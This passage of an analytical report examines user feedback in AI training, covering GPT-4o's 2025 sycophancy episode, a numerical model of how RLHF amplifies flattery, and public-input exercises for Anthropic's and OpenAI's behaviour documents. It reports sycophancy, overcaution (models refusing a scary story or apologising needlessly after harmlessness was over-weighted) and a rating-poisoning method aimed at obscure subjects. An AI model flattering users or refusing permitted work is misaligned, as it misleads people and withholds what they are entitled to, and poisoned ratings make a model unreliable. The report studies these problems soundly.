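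The researchers had less success correcting another bias. Users rarely love an answer that refuses a request, so the reward model sometimes marked down correct refusals. Filtering the training data made little difference, so they relied on the separate safety score instead.

### GPT-4o's April 2025 update

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when it should have corrected them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

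The update combined several changes, including changes to the model's memory of past conversations and to how recent its data was, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has not said how much each change contributed.

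The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Neither test was designed to measure sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the good test results. It released the update, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

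The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour did call this version too sycophantic, and that managers chose it anyway because its users returned more often. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. If the newspaper is right, OpenAI's process detected the problem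 and managers overruled it, so better tests alone would not be enough.

Unlike Tay, GPT-4o went wrong without attackers, while users were honestly reporting which answers they liked. Collecting ten times as many clicks would not have helped, because a larger crowd does not reduce a bias that its members share. The A/B test couldn't correct the bias either, since it mostly measured what the thumbs-up button did, which was whether people liked the answers. The testers were few, but they judged the model against OpenAI's written principles as well as their own taste, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes as the users.

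### How a preference becomes a habit

OpenAI's account gives no figures for its weights, but an invented example shows how such a change could tip a model towards flattery. Suppose 70 per cent of users prefer an agreeable answer to an accurate one, which gives the agreeable answer a lead of 0.85 in the reward from user feedback. The company's main signal gives the accurate answer a lead of 0.5. If the main signal has a weight of 1 and user feedback has a weight of w, the agreeable answer's overall lead is

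0.85w − 0.5.

This becomes positive when w is above 0.5/0.85, or about 0.59.

How often the model gives the agreeable answer also depends on how strongly training pushes it towards high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard formula in which training multiplies the odds of giving one answer instead of another by exp(β × lead), where β is the strength of the push. The table is for a model that gave each answer half the time before this training.

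| Weight on user feedback | Agreeable answer's lead | Share of agreeable answers, β = 1 | Share of agreeable answers, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 38% | 1% |
| 0.5 | −0.075 | 48% | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.095 | 52% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 59% | 97% |

When 70 per cent of users prefer flattery and 30 per cent prefer the accurate answer, strong training that weights users equally produces a model that flatters them 97 per cent of the time and rarely gives the accurate answer.

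The example also shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause a failure together. Adding user feedback with a weight of 0.5 leaves the accurate answer ahead by 0.075. Reducing the main signal's lead from 0.5 to 0.4, with no user feedback, leaves it ahead by 0.4. If the company makes both changes, the agreeable answer leads by 0.025, which testing each change alone would not reveal.

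Rewarding a model for answers people prefer can make it more honest on some questions and more sycophantic on others. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers then generated several answers to each question and picked the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

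A very good correction can also outweigh many mediocre ones. Suppose people prefer an agreeable answer to nine out of ten corrections by 60 to 40, but prefer the tenth correction by 99 to 1. The formula gives the agreeable answer a lead of 0.41 in each of the first nine comparisons and the correction a lead of 4.60 in the tenth, so corrections come out ahead by about 0.09 on average. Training people or models to write tactful, convincing corrections might therefore help, in addition to trying to change what users click on.

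Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to like answers that share it. Thumbs and hearts nearly always come from the person who asked. The researchers haven't tested their suspicion, but it would be easy to ask other people to rate a sample of the same answers and compare the two sets of ratings.

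### Malicious ratings and planted text

Users can also manipulate a model deliberately. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that hundreds of malicious ratings from a single ordinary user were enough to make small models give false information, while their scores on a general test hardly changed. A few hundred documents planted in the training text can also alter a model.

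One dishonest user may be able to influence a model despite millions of honest ones, because honest users do not rate everything. If an attacker picks an obscure subject, there may be no honest ratings about it to outweigh the false ones. The hostile share that a majority vote can survive is therefore a poor guide to the risk. In Hillel and colleagues' main experiments, malicious ratings made up a tenth of the training data, a share that no individual could reach on a popular chatbot. However, they cite work by Souly and colleagues which found that the number of planted texts matters more than their share of the total. It is much less clear whether the attack works against the largest commercial models, whose makers may filter the data they collect.

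### Complaints that contain information

Still, users sometimes know things that the model can't work out. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much users' complaints help. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to an answer, and asked two AI models to improve the answer with or without seeing the objection. They also damaged 500 good answers in four different ways each, for example by naming the wrong software library, to create 2,000 more cases in which they knew exactly what needed fixing. The table shows how often the new answer dealt with the problem.

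| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, real complaints | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model, real complaints | 26% | 53% |
| Larger model, deliberate errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Smaller model, deliberate errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |

The figures for real complaints are less impressive than they look. An AI judge decided whether each new answer had addressed the complaint, which gives an obvious advantage to a model that has read the complaint before answering. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, agreement was poor, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 for the deliberate errors, which makes that part of the experiment more convincing. But the feedback in that part came from the model that had introduced the error, so it was always about a real mistake, whereas actual users are sometimes wrong.

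Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that AI judges can overlook the value of feedback. They looked at real complaints where only the answer written with feedback had addressed the problem, and asked a judge which answer was better overall. The judge chose that answer in only 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller. A company that relies on such a judge might conclude that its users' complaints are worthless.

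This is partly a reply to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which reported mixed results from training a model on the content of users' complaints. The model improved on short questions but not on longer, more complicated ones. Biased judging may partly explain this, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback, so they have not shown that training on it works better than Liu and colleagues found.

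Praise seems to be less useful than complaints. Liu and colleagues found that praise was rare, and that the requests leading to it were slightly more toxic than average. In examples they read, users praised a model for not refusing an improper request, and sometimes encouraged it to go further. But many complaints apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, a model should not learn to give everyone vegan recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to sort the complaints, and it classified only 47.9 per cent as applying to all users.

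A written complaint about a specific error is probably far more useful than a click on a rating button, because other people can check the complaint and the company can see what to fix. A thumbs-down on the same answer might mean that the code was wrong, the tone was annoying or the user was in a bad mood.

### Safeguards and what they lose

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | What it loses |
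|---|---|---|
| Reviewing conversations before training on them | Learning abuse directly from users | Reviewers' time, and quick improvements |
| Limiting how much one account's ratings count | A single user changing the model | Detail from the most active users, and an attacker can open more accounts |
| Giving ratings a small weight | Flattery and reward hacking | Some of what users really want |
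| Asking other people to rate the answers | Users rewarding agreement with their own mistakes | Knowledge of what the user was trying to do |
| Using only complaints that someone can check | Toxic praise and one person's preferences | Most of the data, and nearly everything about tone |
| Penalising agreement with mistaken users | Growing sycophancy | Accurate agreement, if the system wrongly thinks the user is mistaken |
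| Restricting what the model reads when it answers | Copying hateful posts, as Grok did | Context and up-to-date information |
| Letting expert testers block a release | Faults that users enjoy | Speed, and some changes that users would have been right to like |

Shapira and colleagues calculate how large the penalty for agreement needs to be. In the last row of the flattery table, the agreeable answer leads by 0.35, so subtracting 0.35 from its reward would bring its share back to 50 per cent. This stops training from making the model more sycophantic but doesn't reduce the flattery that was already there. The calculation also assumes that software can reliably tell when an answer endorses a false belief. This is difficult when an answer is polite but noncommittal, and training may teach the model to flatter people in ways that the software misses.

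OpenAI promised several changes after the rollback. It would test for sycophancy before each release, invite some users to try new versions early, and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even if the A/B tests looked good. The last promise is the most important because it means testers' doubts could stop a release. It also gives a small group of employees, who may have blind spots, more power over the behaviour of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use. If they published their reasons whenever they overruled users' ratings, outsiders could check for those blind spots. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, also said the company was exploring ways to use broader, democratic feedback. Recruited panels are one way to collect it.

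A company that suspects manipulation can train a second version of the model without the suspicious accounts' ratings and see whether its answers change. This is the vote-deletion test again, but each attempt requires another training run. One round of Meta's training on hearts used 256 specialised processors for one or two days, so a company could test a few groups of accounts but not every user separately. The test would not have caught what went wrong with GPT-4o, because those ratings came from ordinary users who rated sincerely.

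## Asking the public to help write an AI system's rules

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a chatbot's answer, but not what rule they think the chatbot should follow. A company can also ask people about the rules directly. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a behaviour document, a written statement of how their AI systems should act, and both have asked members of the public to help with it. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution.

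In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which looks for ways to give the public a say in AI, had about 1,000 Americans propose rules for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting rules. Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) lists the company's judgement calls, and a paper of the same name by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) gives the full methods and results. In 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers for OpenAI, which described the exercise in *Collective alignment* (2025).

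The two companies went through similar stages, and at each one somebody had to use their discretion.

| Stage | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting participants | The organisers chose US adults who already followed AI | OpenAI chose people in 19 countries who could read English |
| Choosing what they see | The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, and participants wrote the rest | OpenAI chose every prompt and answer |
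| Collecting their views | Participants voted, and the Collective Intelligence Project removed unsuitable statements | Participants ranked answers and gave reasons |
| Finding agreement | A formula scored the statements, and researchers set the cut-off | An AI model ranked the same answers, and OpenAI looked for disagreements |
| Turning it into rules | Researchers merged and reworded statements | Researchers and AI models drafted changes, and internal reviewers decided |
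| Training | Anthropic's engineers set the weights | OpenAI decides how to train its models towards the Spec |
| Evaluating | Anthropic chose the tests | AI models checked proposals against participants' rankings or reasons |

### Choosing the public

Anthropic considered finding participants through social media adverts, opinion pieces, its own contacts and groups such as Black in AI. It decided instead to have a survey company recruit 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and geography.

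The organisers also admitted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, people had sent in spam and off-topic remarks, including one about a vacation. Huang and colleagues assume that the filter didn't bias the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But someone can hear of ChatGPT without reading about it or discussing it with anyone. The participants were probably more like Americans who already followed AI than like Americans in general, and matching them to the population by age and income doesn't correct for that.

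About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States. Suppose 80 per cent of Americans and 40 per cent of everyone else want a chatbot to do something. In a panel that is one-third American, 53 per cent would want it. If Americans made up about 4 per cent of the panel, which is their share of the world's population, the figure would be 42 per cent. Recruitment can therefore decide which side has the majority.

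### Rules or examples

Anthropic's participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, because people in the pilots had been unsure what to propose. Seven of these came from Anthropic's own constitution.

Anthropic thinks these opening statements probably didn't make a material difference, because only the earliest voters would have seen mostly those. However, at least nine of the 75 principles in the final public constitution repeat all or part of one of them, including the principles against torture, threats and racism. Participants might well have proposed similar rules without help, but we can't tell from the experiment.

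Participants submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated them alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It rewrote some clumsy statements instead of deleting them, but removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything that seemed technically impossible. For example, it removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with access to email could report illegal activity today, so removing the same statement now would mean deciding a serious policy question.

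OpenAI gave people examples to judge instead of asking them for rules. It picked prompts that reasonable people might disagree about and offered four answers to each. Three represented different opinions about how to respond, and the fourth came from GPT-4o. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. They also scored criteria for a good answer and wrote their own. Each person reviewed five to twenty prompts.

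Examples show what people mean by their principles. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and argues that a rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases. Two people who both want a chatbot to be "fair" may not discover that they disagree until they see how it answers a question about abortion. But OpenAI's participants could not raise subjects that the prompts didn't cover. Anthropic's participants had more control over the agenda, although they had to write about a chatbot's conduct in the abstract.

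### From votes to principles

Polis sorts people into groups that tend to vote alike. It found two, with 708 and 386 members before the organisers removed invalid data. Anthropic then scored each statement by what Polis calls group-aware consensus, which is a form of bridging. With two groups, the formula is

consensus score = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree.

If 98 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it has 88 per cent support overall but a score of only 0.69. If 86 per cent of each group agree, overall support is slightly lower but the score is higher, at 0.74.

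A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the public constitution. Researchers set this cut-off by working down the public's list from the highest score until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They matched the length because nobody knew whether the training method would work with a very different document. But if Anthropic's constitution had been half as long, about half of these ideas would have been left out.

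Chance probably also affected which statements got in. The participants cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. Both accounts give 34 votes per participant, but that seems to be the number per submitted statement. If all the votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged about 139, with perhaps 49 from the smaller group. When 85 per cent of both groups agree, samples of that size typically shift the score by about 0.05 in either direction. The median score was 0.70, very close to the cut-off, so a second panel might have produced a noticeably different list.

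Most statements were not divisive. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, and the median was 0.25. A statement with 85 per cent in favour, 10 per cent against and 5 per cent passing has that score. Huang and colleagues suggest that public input into AI might cross partisan divides.

I think this is too optimistic, because vague statements are easy to agree with. Under one principle in the public constitution, the model should choose the response that "has the most good qualities", and under others it should choose the most "worthwhile" and "acceptable" response. These principles give a model almost no guidance. Two more specific statements, one putting the common good ahead of individual rights and the other putting individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, failed because the groups didn't agree on them. The final document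 therefore leaves that conflict for the model and the people who train it to settle.

### Turning the principles into a model

Three researchers each merged similar statements independently, then resolved their disagreements about what to merge. Merging kept an idea from counting many times because many people had submitted it. Anthropic concedes that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have better preserved majority opinion.

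The researchers then reworded each statement to suit Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, in which an AI model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. These choices provide the reward signal. The Collective Intelligence Project says in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it found this method promising because written principles directly steer the model.

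However, the rewording can change what people asked for. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", but someone can want a chatbot to be respectful without wanting it to be as respectful as possible. Another principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When a researcher asked the model trained on the public's principles for a very scary story about death, it refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. Whoever proposed the principle may have been worried about menacing AI systems rather than scary fiction.

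Engineers also had a lot of influence. Early versions of both models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses, because the training data rewarded harmlessness much more than helpfulness. Anthropic reduced the weight on harmlessness until the models behaved sensibly. The public had voted for both qualities but had no say in how to balance them. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts. It now thinks this was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts.

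### Whether the public's model was any good

Anthropic compared the model with one that differed only in using the company's own constitution. Researchers found that the two constitutions shared roughly 50 per cent of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and its rules more often covered what the model should do instead of what it should avoid.

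| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

An Elo score is a rating based on head-to-head comparisons, here by paid human raters. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent, which fits the first three rows. On harmlessness, Anthropic's version had a 22-point lead, which was only just statistically significant and means that raters would prefer it about 53 per cent of the time.

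The public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a social bias test, which measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question cannot be answered from the information given. The reduction was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small.

The two models also behaved differently on some controversial subjects. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to give a view. But the public's model more often refused to answer political opinion questions. As a result, although it was trained on rules that a sample of Americans had approved, its answers resembled those of every political group less closely than the other model's did, by two to three percentage points.

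Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured how well the model followed its constitution. The tests also didn't show whether participants preferred the model. The organisers could have shown participants unlabelled answers from both models and asked which came closer to what they had wanted. Training more models on a second panel's rules would also help show how much of the difference came from these particular 1,002 people.

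### What 80 per cent agreement means

OpenAI wanted to know where the public disagreed with its existing Model Spec. Participants ranked answers without being asked to read the document, and an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

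It's hard to tell whether 80 per cent is good without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. Suppose that for every pair of answers, 80 per cent of people prefer the same one. A document that always matched the majority's preference would then match people's choices 80 per cent of the time, the highest rate possible. But if people were nearly unanimous, 80 per cent would mean that the Spec's choice often differed from the majority's.

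The agreement may also be partly due to the AI model's earlier training. OpenAI points out that the model had learned from data on human preferences before it applied the Spec, and that this probably affected how it read the document. One check would be to have the model rank the answers without seeing the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the original result would reveal little about what the Spec contributed.

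OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether the wording improved agreement with participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model judged whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but a researcher can't carefully read a million people's responses.

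The proposals went to internal reviewers, who adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. One adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, reproduces the new wording, which allows political content for a broad audience whatever the subject, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. Participants also supported letting the model write more tailored political content, and erotica for consenting adults, but the reviewers adopted neither proposal. LLMBase, a website that summarised the exercise, reports that OpenAI declined the proposal on political content because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale, and deferred the one on erotica. OwnYourAI lists both as deferred.

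OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the participants, and it admits that it may have misread what they wanted. Asking them whether these were the rules they had in mind would have taken little work compared with the rest of the exercise.

### The company's veto

In both exercises, the company could accept or ignore the public's input. The legal scholar Abiri (2026) objects to this arrangement in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. He praises the seriousness of the new constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, but argues that publishing a document doesn't make its writers accountable to the people it affects. He is particularly frustrated that Anthropic showed in 2023 that public input was feasible and then, in his view, used none of what it had learned. He would like public institutions to have authority over such documents, perhaps with citizens helping to draft them.

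Abiri reads the 50 per cent overlap in 2023 as 50 per cent divergence, which makes the disagreement sound larger than it was. Researchers counted the concepts that appeared in each document, so a principle about creativity that appeared only in the public's version counted as a difference even if nobody at Anthropic objected to it. But his complaint about authority would stand even if the documents had matched perfectly, because Anthropic could still have changed its own version later.

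OpenAI's best defence of its veto is that individual raters cannot see some risks. Someone who sees one political message tailored to an undecided nurse may reasonably find it useful, but can't see what happens if a campaign sends ten million such messages, each playing on a different person's fears. OpenAI's reviewers also considered whether a model could reliably infer a user's intentions, which a participant would find hard to judge from one prompt.

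That is a good reason for someone to be able to say no, but not for the company to have the final say without further checks. A company can cite hidden risks whenever it dislikes a result, and it may have commercial reasons it doesn't mention. If OpenAI thinks participants would change their minds once they understood the risk of mass manipulation, it can explain the risk to a random half of a new panel and compare their answers with those of the other half. If the informed half still wants the rule, the company can refuse and publish its reasons. OpenAI has done part of this by listing proposals it didn't adopt.

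The 1,002 Americans provided valuable evidence about what the public might accept, but a panel does not have democratic authority merely because it resembles the population. Nobody elected these people, and the public could not remove them. A legislature that wanted to bind AI companies would still have to pass a law.

### People whom consensus leaves out

Critics also worry that consensus rules erase minorities. The formula used in 2023 protects a minority if its members vote alike on many statements and Polis identifies them as a group. It does not protect a small number of people who share one unusual need. Suppose 5 per cent of participants use screen readers, all of them want a rule that answers should avoid complicated tables, and they are spread evenly across the two groups. If 60 per cent of the other participants agree and the rest pass, having no opinion, each group shows 62 per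 cent support. The score is 0.38, so the proposed rule fails even though nobody opposes it.

In the actual experiment, a principle about accommodating people with disabilities made it into the public constitution because most other participants also supported it. People outside the United States fared worse. Anthropic's constitution had four principles against offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The organisers included a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives among their 21 opening statements, but the public constitution has no such principle. People in non-Western countries, who had the most reason to want one, were not in the sample.

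Recruiting people from more countries would give them a vote, but it would probably also make agreement harder to find. For Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released in 2025, Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports substantial variation in what these people wanted from AI models. Some of that variation is presumably between people in the same country, so giving each country its own rules would not satisfy everyone either.

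The title's "monoculture" refers to a problem with AI models that also matters for collecting opinions. If all the available answers are alike, people who want something different cannot show it, and the organiser may mistake the lack of choice for agreement. OpenAI sensibly guarded against this by writing three answers from different points of view, although its own staff and models still chose those points of view.

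OpenAI concedes that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests it might eventually offer several. This would work well for tone or political balance, where one user's choice hardly affects anyone else, but badly for rules about manipulation or weapons, because the people at risk are usually not the ones choosing the settings.

### What an open call would change

Both companies recruited their participants instead of inviting everyone. This makes it much harder for a campaign to send its supporters to swamp a vote (brigading), but it doesn't guarantee that every participant is a real person answering unaided.

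An open call using the 2023 formula would be especially easy to obstruct. Suppose two groups each support a rule by 90 per cent, which gives it a score of 0.81. Enough campaigners then join for Polis to identify them as a third group, and only 10 per cent of them support the rule. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.08. The campaigners don't need a majority, because multiplying the groups' support gives each group something close to a veto. This also protects genuine minorities, and the formula has no means of distinguishing them from campaigners.

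The drawback of recruitment is that the organisers control who takes part and, in OpenAI's case, which subjects come up. A mixed process would avoid much of this. Anyone could submit a rule or a troubling example, and a recruited panel would then vote on a random selection of submissions as well as those the organisers picked. Campaigners could still flood the first stage with near-identical submissions, but merging duplicates would limit the effect, and the campaigners would have no votes in the second stage. Someone outside the company should probably do the merging, since whoever does it effectively decides which complaints the panel sees.

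### How the companies write these documents now

OpenAI had used public input before August 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which announced that February's revision, describes pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the model's behaviour. OpenAI said early findings had directly informed some changes, but that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

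Employees still do most of the work of writing OpenAI's Model Spec. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Outsiders can comment through feedback forms and public criticism. The Spec's rules form a hierarchy in which users can override many defaults, such as tone, but not the hard rules against serious harm. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was less likely to adopt public proposals for rules higher in this hierarchy, so the public has most influence over the rules that individual users can often change themselves.

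Anthropic's current constitution is a long explanation of the company's reasoning, written mainly for its model, Claude, to learn from, whereas the 2023 version was a list of separate principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits several Claude models as co-authors. Anthropic says it asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback. Willison counted fifteen named outside reviewers, two of them Catholic clergy. The document covers only the company's general-access models, so even a public vote on every line would not affect some specialised models.

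The new format would also make the 2023 method harder to repeat. People can vote on "The AI should not lie" in a few seconds, but they can't sensibly click "agree" on several pages about how to balance honesty with compassion. A panel could still judge how the model behaves in particular cases, as OpenAI's participants did, or compare two drafts of a disputed passage.

Anthropic has since consulted more widely. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its discussions with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which it hopes might inform the constitution. One conversation, about how mentors support people's consciences, led Anthropic to give Claude a tool that returns a reminder of Claude's ethical commitments. In experiments that built the tool into Claude's decisions, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests,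 though Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause. A yes-or-no vote would be unlikely to produce an idea like this, but consulting a few invited scholars doesn't show what share of the public would accept a rule.

Neither company seems to have put its behaviour document to a new public panel in 2026. OpenAI said in March that it was investing in such methods, but it didn't announce another exercise. The nearest thing is the dataset in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), released in January. It pairs contested prompts with criteria written by a crowd, so researchers can see why people preferred an answer as well as which one they chose. *CoVal* found that scores based on these criteria could predict rankings that had not been used to build the scores. That could make the next exercise easier to interpret, but predicting people's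 choices doesn't give them the power to decide.
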